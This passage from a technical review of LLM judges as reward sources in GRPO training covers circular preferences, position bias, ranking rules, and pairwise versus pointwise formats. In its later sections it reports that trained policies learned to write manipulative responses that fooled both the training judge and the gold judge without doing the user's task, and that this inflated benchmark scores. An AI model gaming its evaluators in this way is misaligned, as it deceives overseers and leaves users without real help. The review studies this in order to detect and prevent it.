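Many contradictory ties come from differences too small for the judge to detect, and aren't really errors. Suppose three essays are worth 5.0, 5.4 and 5.8, and a judge can detect only differences of more than half a point. It will call the first two equal and the last two equal, and correctly prefer the third to the first. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) found mostly this type of contradiction when six recent judges compared 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality.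 It made up 3.6% to 29.3% of triples, depending on the judge and the texts. Strict circles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, made up 0.0% for every judge on both sets of texts.

How often a judge contradicted itself was also a poor guide to how well it ranked the texts. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict when the two texts swapped places in only 22% of the readability comparisons, yet its final ranking correlated at 0.68 with the teachers' ranking. GPT-5.4-nano kept its verdict in 78% and reached 0.69. Consistency on pairs that were far apart in quality predicted ranking accuracy much better than overall consistency did, though with only 12 combinations the experiment could detect only strong relationships.

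Their explanation is that mistakes on close pairs do little harm and average out over many comparisons. This is less reassuring for training. In a GRPO group of four, each response has only three opponents, so there is little averaging within the group. All four responses come from the same policy, so close pairs are common.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured circles in groups of four in *Voting with the Graph*, using prompts from a benchmark for reward models. The share of groups containing a circle ranged from 5.0% with GPT-5.2 as the judge to 8.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 62.5% for random verdicts. A group of four contains four triples, and at most two of them can be circular if there are no ties, so these rates correspond to roughly 1% to 4% of triples. This is close to GPT-4-Turbo's rate on models of similar quality.

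Pointwise scores can't produce a preference cycle, as Wang and colleagues point out for expected scores, but they can still rank responses incorrectly.

### Which circles survive repeated judging

Position bias can make a judge's preferences circular even when three responses are equally good. If the judge always prefers whichever response comes first, and the developer shows A before B, B before C and C before A, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the developer instead shows A before B and C, and B before C, the same bias ranks A first, B second and C third, even though they are equally good. Judging each pair in both orders turns all three comparisons into ties.

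In the test with three models of similar quality, GPT-4-Turbo contradicted itself on 68 instructions, and 23 of these contradictions were circles. On all but one of the 68, changing the order had reversed at least one verdict, and the exception was a circle. Circles occurred on 3.7% of the instructions with an order-dependent verdict and on 0.5% of the others. Position may not have caused the other 67 contradictions, because close pairs are sensitive to other sources of noise too. Using both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions by 17% to 44% compared with choosing one order at random. GPT-3.5-Turbo's contradictions rose slightly because so many of its comparisons became ties.

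Having the judge reason before its verdict had mixed effects. The number of instructions on which all three of GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts stayed the same when the order changed rose from 217 to 301, but the number of circles also rose, from 23 to 47. Only one of the 47 was among the 301 stable cases. *TrustJudge* reports contradictions in 44.6% of sets of four for a reasoning model based on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 20.3% for Llama-3.1-8B itself. Judges that reason at length may therefore need repeated calls more than judges that answer immediately.

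Repeating each comparison can separate noise from a genuine circular preference. Suppose a judge prefers A to B in 70% of calls, B to C in 70% and A to C in 80%. Its underlying preferences rank A first, B second and C third, but single calls produce a circle 17% of the time. Taking the majority of nine calls for each pair reduces that rate to 2.5%. If the judge instead prefers C to A in 70% of calls, its underlying preferences are circular. Single calls then produce a circle 37% of the time, and majorities of nine produce one 73% of the time.

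A judge could have stable circular preferences if it compares explanations on accuracy, clarity and brevity and prefers whichever is better on at least two. The three criteria can then produce a circle, just as three groups of consistent raters can. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, a reward model's scores can reproduce the direction of every preference if and only if the preferences contain no such circles.

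The measurements suggest that stable circles are rare. With its ordinary prompt, GPT-4-Turbo produced only one circle that survived a change of order across 805 instructions, and Brocai and Becker found virtually none. In the tests that didn't offer the judge a tie, the highest rate was 5 circles in the 268 instructions where changing the order didn't change the verdicts, when GPT-4-Turbo reasoned with a checklist. Liu and colleagues also attribute circles mainly to random error, but this follows from an assumed model of the judge's noise. None of these experiments used responses sampled from a policy during training, where the differences between responses may be smaller.

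### Why rankings change with the baseline

Xu and colleagues also ranked 20 models by their win rates against a baseline, using each model as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models held the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% kept their positions between two rankings.

Xu and colleagues attribute this instability to contradictory preferences, but when they used both orders and repeated calls, they found no circles in the models' overall win rates, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They did find smaller departures from the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts that two evenly matched models will beat a third equally often. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were evenly matched, but GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time.

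Rankings can change with the baseline even if the judge never contradicts itself. Suppose model A's answers are always worth 5, while model B's are worth 3 on half of the prompts and 9 on the rest. Against a baseline whose answers are always worth 4, A wins every time and B wins half the time. Against a baseline worth 6, A never wins and B still wins half the time. The ranking reverses even though every verdict is correct. A ranking that changes with the baseline is therefore a good reason to use several opponents, but weak evidence that the judge's preferences are circular.

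The remedy that Xu and colleagues tested fits this explanation. They compared every model with every other and fitted the results with a Bradley–Terry model, which can't represent circular preferences. This still raised the correlation with a human-voted leaderboard from 95.0% to 96.4% after adjusting for length.

### What one circle does to a group of four

Suppose a judge prefers response A to B, B to C and C to A, and prefers all three to D. A, B and C each win two comparisons and D wins none. With wins as the reward, GRPO gives A, B and C an advantage of 0.58 each and D an advantage of −1.73. The policy learns to avoid D but does not learn which of the other three is best.

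If the true order is A, B, C, D and the judge's only mistake was to prefer C to A, correct verdicts would have given advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The mistake more than halves A's advantage and turns C's from negative to positive. Random mistakes like this partly cancel over many groups, but a judge that consistently preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would leave the three responses tied every time.

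A judge can produce few circles and still give many wrong verdicts. If it wrongly prefers B to A, its verdicts still form a consistent ranking, with the top two responses reversed. The same is true of any single mistake between neighbours in the true order, and these are the pairs a judge is most likely to get wrong. A single mistake produces a circle only when the two responses are at least two places apart.

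A developer can combine the verdicts into one ranking with Kemeny's rule, which selects the ranking that disagrees with the fewest verdicts. Suppose the judge compares each pair ten times and prefers A to B eight times, B to C seven times and C to A six times.

| Ranking | Votes overruled |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 + 3 + 6 = 11 |
| C, A, B | 4 + 2 + 7 = 13 |
| B, C, A | 8 + 3 + 4 = 15 |
| A, C, B | 6 + 2 + 7 = 15 |
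| B, A, C | 8 + 3 + 6 = 17 |
| C, B, A | 4 + 7 + 8 = 19 |

The rule gives the order A, B, C, with D last. Rewards based on this ranking give the same advantages as any other strict ranking. This helps if the preference for C over A was noise. If the preference was genuine, the ranking discards it and rewards A far more than C, although the judge chose C in six of ten calls. The ranking also discards the size of each majority, so eight votes to two counts the same as six to four.

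With only one call per pair, the rule can't resolve a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B each overrule one verdict, so the choice among them depends on how the program breaks ties. GRPO would then reward one response more than another only because of the tie-break.

Averaging the votes is a simpler alternative. If D loses every call, A, B, C and D have average win totals of 2.2, 1.9, 1.9 and 0, and advantages of 0.80, 0.46, 0.46 and −1.72. A scores higher than C without the developer imposing a full ranking, and the gap is small because the votes were divided.

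### Whether training suffers

Liu and colleagues removed circular preferences from the judge's verdicts before computing the rewards used to train policies. Their method finds an approximate ranking, deletes the verdicts that contradict it and rewards each response with its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. They compared this reward with several others based on the same judge, Qwen3-32B, including Elo ratings, which smooth out contradictions statistically.

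| Reward | Qwen3-14B, Arena-Hard | Qwen3-14B, WritingBench | Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen3-8B, WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.1 | 7.95 | 49.2 | 7.65 |
| Elo ratings | 52.0 | 8.32 | 50.9 | 8.19 |
| Circles removed | 52.9 | 8.56 | 52.5 | 8.37 |

The Arena-Hard differences are within or close to the reported margins of error, while those on WritingBench are clearer. But the differences may not come from the circles. In a group of four responses without circles or ties, the method gives rewards of 3, 1, −1 and −3, which produce the same advantages as plain win rates. Elo ratings can space the same responses differently, so the gain over Elo could come from ordinary groups, which far outnumber circular ones.

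Wang and colleagues apply Kemeny ranking during training in *RRC*, and leaving it out lowered AlpacaEval scores by 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter judge and 1.9 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. But Kemeny ranking also breaks ties in the judge's votes, so we can't attribute these drops to circles alone either. The training runs in *TrustJudge* compare a five-point scale with a 100-point one and don't test how to handle circles.

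Neither these experiments nor the earlier ones on Nash learning and self-play compare a game-based method with a Bradley–Terry reward when the judge is a language model known to have stable circular preferences.

A clean test would use two matched sets of prompts, one on which the judge's preferences stay circular over repeated calls in both orders and one on which its verdicts form a ranking. On each set, the developer would train one copy of the policy with a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to the judge's verdicts and another with a game-based method that uses the verdicts directly. If circular preferences matter, the two methods' results should differ more on the first set than on the second. People would also have to compare the resulting responses, since a policy that better satisfies the judge's circular preferences may not serve readers any better.

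## Does the format or the judge decide how soon training goes wrong?

If judges' preferences rarely form stable cycles, the choice between formats depends mostly on how reliable each one stays during training. Supporters of comparisons blame absolute scores for reward hacking, because GRPO magnifies tiny differences between them. Sceptics reply that a policy will exploit a judge's weaknesses whatever the format.

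Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments that changed the format and the judge together, so we can't tell which one decides how soon training goes wrong. In the Pref-GRPO image experiments, for example, most of the gain came with a different judge.

"Going wrong" here means that the gold reward falls from its peak while the proxy reward holds steady or keeps rising. A better format might delay the peak, raise it, or both. A benchmark score taken at the end of training doesn't show when the peak occurred or how high it was.

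### One judge and several ways to use it

In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues kept the judge fixed and varied how its comparisons became rewards. They trained judges with 3 and 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 human preferences with written reasons, then used the judges to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO in groups of eight.

In the simplest method, a response's reward is its probability of beating the one that the current policy writes by always picking the most likely next token. The other methods count wins, either against siblings or against eight "anchors", which are baseline responses that a fixed policy wrote in advance. With voting, the judge repeats every comparison eight times and the majority decides.

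The table gives the results with the 8B judge for policies that reason before they answer. The number of calls follows from each method's description.

| Reward used in training | Judge calls per group | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 27.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| Scalar reward model | 8 | 33.2 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Preference probability | 8 | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
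| Wins against siblings | 28 | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Wins against anchors | 64 | 39.4 | 58.1 | 47.8 |
| Wins against siblings, with voting | 224 | 40.0 | 57.8 | 47.4 |
| Wins against anchors, with voting | 512 | 41.3 | 59.8 | 48.6 |

Among the four methods that count wins, the AlpacaEval score rises with each increase in calls, so the extra calls may have produced the gains.

Wang and colleagues tested this with the 3B judge by giving the probability method more calls. The policy scored 32.8 on AlpacaEval with a majority vote over repeated calls and 30.1 with averaged probabilities, compared with 36.4 for wins against siblings and 35.8 for wins against anchors. They describe the number of calls as matched, although the match must be loose, since siblings need 28 calls and anchors 64. Still, repeating the same comparison didn't close the gap.

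The number of opponents may matter more than the number of judge calls. A majority vote against one opponent can produce only two reward values, while counting wins against eight anchors allows nine. Averaging probabilities doesn't help much if the judge is nearly certain every time. When Wang and colleagues trained a separate judge to reason and then grade single responses, 88% of its probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9. They didn't test the average probability of beating eight anchors as a reward. That test would show whether counting wins matters with several opponents.

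Averaging repeated calls also scored lower than a single call, which reached 31.4. Averaging should reduce noise, so a difference of about a point between these runs may be due to chance.

The two judge sizes allow a rough comparison of the judge's effect with the reward's. With the 3B judge and preference probabilities, the AlpacaEval score was 31.4. Moving to the 8B judge alone raised it to 35.8, as did switching to anchors alone. On WildBench, switching to anchors mattered more, adding 6.6 points with the 3B judge and 9.8 with the 8B judge. Moving to the 8B judge added only 1.3 points with anchors and lowered the score with preference probabilities.

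None of this tests pointwise scores against comparisons from the same judge, because even the probability method compares two responses. The only pointwise reward came from the scalar model, which had the same preference labels but not the written reasons.

The results also can't show when training went wrong. Wang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and kept the one that did best on 500 validation prompts under AlpacaEval's protocol. If a policy improved for 300 steps and then collapsed, its published score would come from before the collapse.

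### The argument for a fixed opponent

Wang and colleagues argue that anchors should come from a policy that doesn't change. If the current policy writes them, training improves the anchors along with the responses, so the same response earns less later in training than it did at the start. In their derivation, the average reward $J$ then changes for two reasons:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]}_{\text{improvement}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\big]}_{\text{drift}}.$$

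Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $r_\theta$ for the reward, which depends on $\theta$ through the anchors. The improvement term makes winning responses more likely. The drift term is the change in reward as the anchors change, and it is zero if the anchors are fixed. Wang and colleagues conclude that fixed anchors give the policy a stationary target and steadier training.

The drift term is a weak reason to expect steadier training, even though the target stays still, because GRPO treats rewards as given numbers and never computes that term. If the responses and the anchors both come from the current policy, the average win rate is always one half, so $J$ can't change and the drift and improvement terms cancel exactly. Training on sibling comparisons still works because GRPO follows only the improvement term. A fall in reward shared by all the responses to a prompt also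 cancels out.

In the experiments, anchors had a small advantage over siblings. Without voting, anchors were 0.7 points ahead on AlpacaEval with the 8B judge and 0.6 points behind with the 3B judge, even though they used more than twice as many calls. They were ahead on WildBench with both judges, by 1.5 and 1.2 points.

The same paper presents anchors as needing less computation than sibling comparisons. For a group of eight, each anchor adds eight calls, while comparing every pair of siblings takes 28, so anchors save calls only if there are three or fewer. Training nevertheless took less time with anchors, at a reported 10.6 hours compared with 13.2 for siblings. The number of calls doesn't explain this, so the difference may come from how the software scheduled them.

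Additional anchors helped less and less, and at 256 anchors the results levelled off or fell slightly. Wang and colleagues suspect that so many anchors from one policy mostly repeat each other.

### Single responses, pairs and triplets

Aggarwal and colleagues compared formats more directly. They used Qwen3-1.7B as both the policy and the judge, with no special training for judging, and trained the policy on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. The judge scored responses one at a time, in pairs or in threes. Even when it compared pairs, the reward was an average score from 0 to 10 rather than a count of wins.

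The table shows the results for groups of eight. The AlpacaEval columns show win rates, the first adjusted for length and the second unadjusted. The last two columns show results from the two parts of Arena-Hard 2.0.

| What the judge sees | Judge calls per group | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 37.5 | 39.2 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
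| One response | 8 | 40.1 | 46.2 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| A response and a random pivot | 14 | 41.0 | 42.8 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| Every pair | 56 | 43.9 | 49.2 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| Every triplet | At least 56 | 42.0 | 48.1 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

Scoring every pair beat pointwise scoring on all four measures. The difference on hard prompts is well outside the margins of error, while the margins for creative writing overlap. Training with pointwise scores didn't improve the policy on hard prompts.

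Every run used the same judge, but the number of calls to it varied. Pointwise scoring gave each response one score, while scoring every pair in both orders gave each response 14 scores to average. The averaging alone could make the reward more accurate, even if seeing responses side by side didn't help the judge.

Suppose one response is half a point better than another and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. If the judge scores each response once, the better one gets the higher score 64% of the time. If it scores each seven times, the better one has the higher average 83% of the time. For eight responses, that would take 56 calls, the same number as scoring every pair. Averaging repeated scores reduces noise without the judge having to see two responses together, and it helped pointwise scoring in the IRPM and CE-RM experiments.

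The run with a random pivot gives some idea of how much the number of calls matters. The judge still sees two responses at a time, but the run uses 14 calls, not many more than pointwise scoring. On length-adjusted AlpacaEval, it gained 0.9 of the 3.8 points that scoring every pair gained, so about three-quarters of the gain came from comparing more pairs. It gained 1.0 of 3.2 points on hard prompts and 1.5 of 2.3 in creative writing.

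This division is only approximate. Comparing every pair, instead of comparing each response with a pivot, also gives each response more opponents, and in *RRC* new opponents seemed to help more than repeated calls. Without the length adjustment, the pivot run scored 42.8, below the pointwise run's 46.2. The comparison lacks a control, a pointwise run with seven scores per response, but Aggarwal and colleagues present it as a test of using more computation on judging, which doesn't require that control.

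### Changing the judge and keeping pointwise scores

Aggarwal and colleagues also trained the same policy on WildChat prompts with two scalar reward models, Skywork and Athene, which each have 8 billion parameters and score one response at a time. The Skywork run reached 43.0 on length-adjusted AlpacaEval, close to the 43.9 from scoring every pair with the 1.7B judge. The Athene run reached only 38.0, but its creative writing score of 15.8 was higher than that of any format in the table.

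Switching between these two pointwise judges changed the AlpacaEval score by 5.0 points and the creative-writing score by 7.4. Keeping the 1.7B judge and changing the format changed those scores by at most 3.8 and 2.3 points. The format mattered more on hard prompts, where changing it made a difference of up to 4.8 points, compared with 1.7 for switching between the two pointwise judges.

The judge made a larger difference in mathematics, where every judge scored one response at a time without a reference answer. The policy's average score over five competitions started at 35.20. It fell to 29.75 when Athene supplied the reward and rose to 43.41 with the 32B judge that was trained on the policy's own responses.

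The judge's training data also mattered. Two other versions of the 32B judge learned from the responses of either a Llama model or a larger Qwen model, and became more accurate at judging those responses. But the policies trained with them scored 41.08 and 40.41, slightly below the 41.88 reached using the same judge without this training. A judge can therefore improve on a test set without getting better at judging the policy it is used to train.

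These are final scores, so they show that a better judge can train a better policy but not that it delays the point where training goes wrong.

### Following the gold score through training

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tracked the gold score throughout training. They adapted Gao and colleagues' design, using gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models on about 164,000 of these examples to act as training judges. Since the gold judge supplied the labels and later assessed the policies, any gap between the training judges' scores and the gold scores came from what the smaller judges had failed to learn.

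Some of the training judges gave a score immediately. Others reasoned first. The reasoning judges learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then trained with GRPO, where their reward was

$$1-\frac{(\hat s-s)^2}{81}$$

for predicting a score of $\hat s$ when the gold judge had given $s$. A judge that predicted 7 instead of 9 would therefore earn about 0.95.

Liu and colleagues then trained three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps. They used the judge's expected score as the reward to separate responses more finely.

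Within pointwise scoring, the judge affected how soon training went wrong. With judges that didn't reason, most policies eventually received the top score of 9 from the training judge. Their gold scores rose at first and then fell sharply. A larger judge generally delayed the fall and raised the peak, but even a judge with 14 billion parameters didn't prevent the fall. Liu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty at four strengths, and none of them prevented it.

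With the reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the training scores again approached 9, but the gold scores kept rising too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Based on the gold scores alone, the training looks successful.

Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from the Llama policy and found that it had learned to write text that convinced the judge it deserved a high score without doing what the user had asked. The gold judge kept rewarding these responses even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the behaviour. The policy had started to exploit the gold judge as well, so a rising gold score no longer meant better responses.

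Agreement with the gold judge on fixed responses didn't predict which pattern would appear.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, without imitating the gold judge | 85.1 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, without imitating the gold judge | 86.0 | Fell |
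| 4B, reasoning, after imitating the gold judge | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning, after imitating the gold judge | 89.3 | Rose |

(Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, on which 100 is perfect.)

The gold score therefore kept rising only when the training judge had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning as well as to reason. This may be because the training judge copied the gold judge's weaknesses along with its standards, so a policy that learned to fool the smaller training judge could also fool the larger gold judge. Liu and colleagues put more emphasis on the benefits of detailed supervision. Both explanations could be true, but if the copied weaknesses matter, the gold judge's scores are not a reliable measure of those benefits.

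### The same failures with comparisons

Liu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with pairwise judges. They trained two versions of Qwen3-8B on the gold judge's comparisons, one with reasoning and one without, and rewarded each of the Llama policy's responses with its win rate against the policy's other responses to the same prompt. On fixed responses, the reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge 94.8% of the time, and the judge without reasoning agreed 90.0% of the time.

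Comparisons led to much the same outcome as pointwise scores. The policy trained with the judge that didn't reason kept winning more comparisons according to that judge, while the gold judge increasingly preferred the baseline, GPT-4o. The policy trained with the reasoning judge did well according to both that judge and the gold judge, again by writing manipulative responses.

The experiment doesn't settle whether one format fails sooner. The pairwise judges had the same base model and annotator as the 8B pointwise judges but were called far more often. Training on comparisons took about six times as long on the same hardware, so Liu and colleagues didn't run it at a larger scale. In the final evaluation, the gold judge scored responses from 0 to 9 for the pointwise runs but compared them with GPT-4o's for the pairwise runs. A one-point fall in score therefore can't be compared directly with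 a fall of ten percentage points in win rate.

The results are evidence against the idea that absolute scores are the main cause of reward hacking, and against relying on a better judge to prevent it. Putting a reference answer in the judge's prompt doesn't always prevent it either, since the judge on GSM8K was exploited despite having one.

### Why pairwise benchmarks may favour pairwise training

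AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both measure a policy by having a language model compare its responses with a baseline's. Training on comparisons optimises a policy for a very similar test. If seeing two responses together makes judges favour certain features, both training and the benchmark reward those features.

Tripathi and colleagues' distractor tests suggest how this could happen, since irrelevant changes flipped pairwise preferences far more often than preferences derived from absolute scores. Suppose two policies are equal in quality to the baseline, and an assertive tone adds 0.5 to a response's log-odds of winning a comparison. If only the policy trained on comparisons has learned to be assertive, it will win 62% of its comparisons with the baseline and the other policy will win 50%, so the benchmark would show a 12-point advantage despite their equal quality.

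The Arena-Hard results in Liu and colleagues' experiment show how misleading such a benchmark can become. GPT-4.1 was the judge, and the scores below are adjusted for style features such as length and formatting. OpenAI's o3 was one of the strongest models in the comparison.

| Policy | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the 8B pairwise judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
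| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the 4B pointwise judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |

The small Llama policy trained on comparisons scored 47 points higher on hard prompts than the other Llama policy, more than doubling its score, and nearly matched o3. But both Llama policies had learned to manipulate judges, so the gap may mostly reflect how well their manipulation worked on a judge that compares responses. The judges also differed in size. Without the adjustment for style, the policy trained on comparisons scored 97.2, far above o3's 80.8.

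The creative-writing scores limit how much the format can explain. The policy trained on pointwise scores did almost as well as the one trained on comparisons, and its way of fooling one judge also worked on a different judge that used a different format.

*RRC* provides evidence that a pairwise advantage can be real. The policy trained with anchors beat the one trained with the scalar reward model by 8.3 points on WildBench, which scores responses one at a time, and by 6.2 points on AlpacaEval, which compares pairs of responses. It also led by 5.8 points on MATH-500, where answers are right or wrong. A bias in pairwise benchmarks can't explain the leads on WildBench and MATH-500, though WildBench uses a language-model judge that may share some preferences with the judges used in training.

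A pointwise benchmark could have the opposite bias and favour policies that have learned what earns a high score when each answer is judged alone. Using both kinds of benchmark would expose a bias that affects only one of them, but not a weakness they share.

### An experiment that could settle the matter

A decisive experiment would vary the format and the judge separately. For each judge, the developer could train three copies of the same policy with groups of eight and 56 judge calls per group.

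| Reward | What the judge sees | How the 56 calls are used |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | One response | Seven scores per response |
| Win rate computed from average scores | One response | Seven scores per response |
| Win rate from comparisons | Two responses | Every pair in both orders |

Comparing the run that uses average scores with the run that uses win rates computed from them would show the effect of converting scores into ranks. Any further difference in the run with direct comparisons would come from letting the judge see two responses together. Repeating all three runs with a weaker and a stronger judge would show whether the format or the judge matters more, and whether seeing responses side by side helps only one of the judges.

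Each judge should be a single model that can work in both formats and was trained for both using labels on the same responses. Its accuracy may still differ between formats. The developer should measure this difference on the policy's current responses throughout training, but not try to remove it, because it is part of the format's effect. Each comparison also uses more tokens than a pointwise score, so the same number of calls requires more computation. If the experiment matched the number of tokens instead, the pointwise judge would get a few more calls.

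Researchers should plot the gold score against the policy's KL divergence from its starting point as well as against training steps. Suppose the gold score peaks at step 500 with pointwise scores and at step 900 with comparisons, but both peaks have the same height and occur at the same KL divergence. Then comparisons have only slowed training, which a lower learning rate could also do. If the peak with comparisons is higher and occurs at a larger KL divergence, the format has led the policy toward better responses.

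The gold measure must not share the judge's weaknesses. Given Liu and colleagues' results, another language model isn't enough by itself, particularly one that supplied the judge's training labels. Human raters who don't know which run produced each response could score single responses and also compare pairs, so that the measure favours neither format. They would need about 800 comparisons between two policies to reliably detect a true preference of 55% to 45%. Some prompts should also have checks, such as unit tests, that neither the policy nor the judge can see.

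Training has to continue well past the usual stopping point, because in Liu and colleagues' runs the most serious exploitation took hold only after 700 to 1,000 steps. Each run also needs repeating with different random seeds, so two judges, three rewards and three seeds require 18 runs. A pointwise run of 1,200 steps took Liu and colleagues about 120 hours on 64 GPUs. If 56 calls per group make a run six times as long, the full experiment would take more than 800,000 GPU-hours at that scale, so a first version would need smaller models.

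Liu and colleagues' experiment already has several of these features, including the same source of labels for both formats, an 8B judge in each and gold scores throughout training. It does not use equal numbers of calls or a common gold measure, and it does not compare the formats at equal distances from the starting policy.

If the gold score peaks at about the same distance with all three rewards, and the stronger judge moves that peak outward for each of them, developers should focus on improving the judge. If comparisons move the peak outward with both judges, they are worth the extra judge calls. The effect of the format could also depend on the judge's strength. A weak judge might benefit from seeing two responses because it can't keep a steady standard, while a strong judge might not benefit and might become open to a new kind of manipulation.
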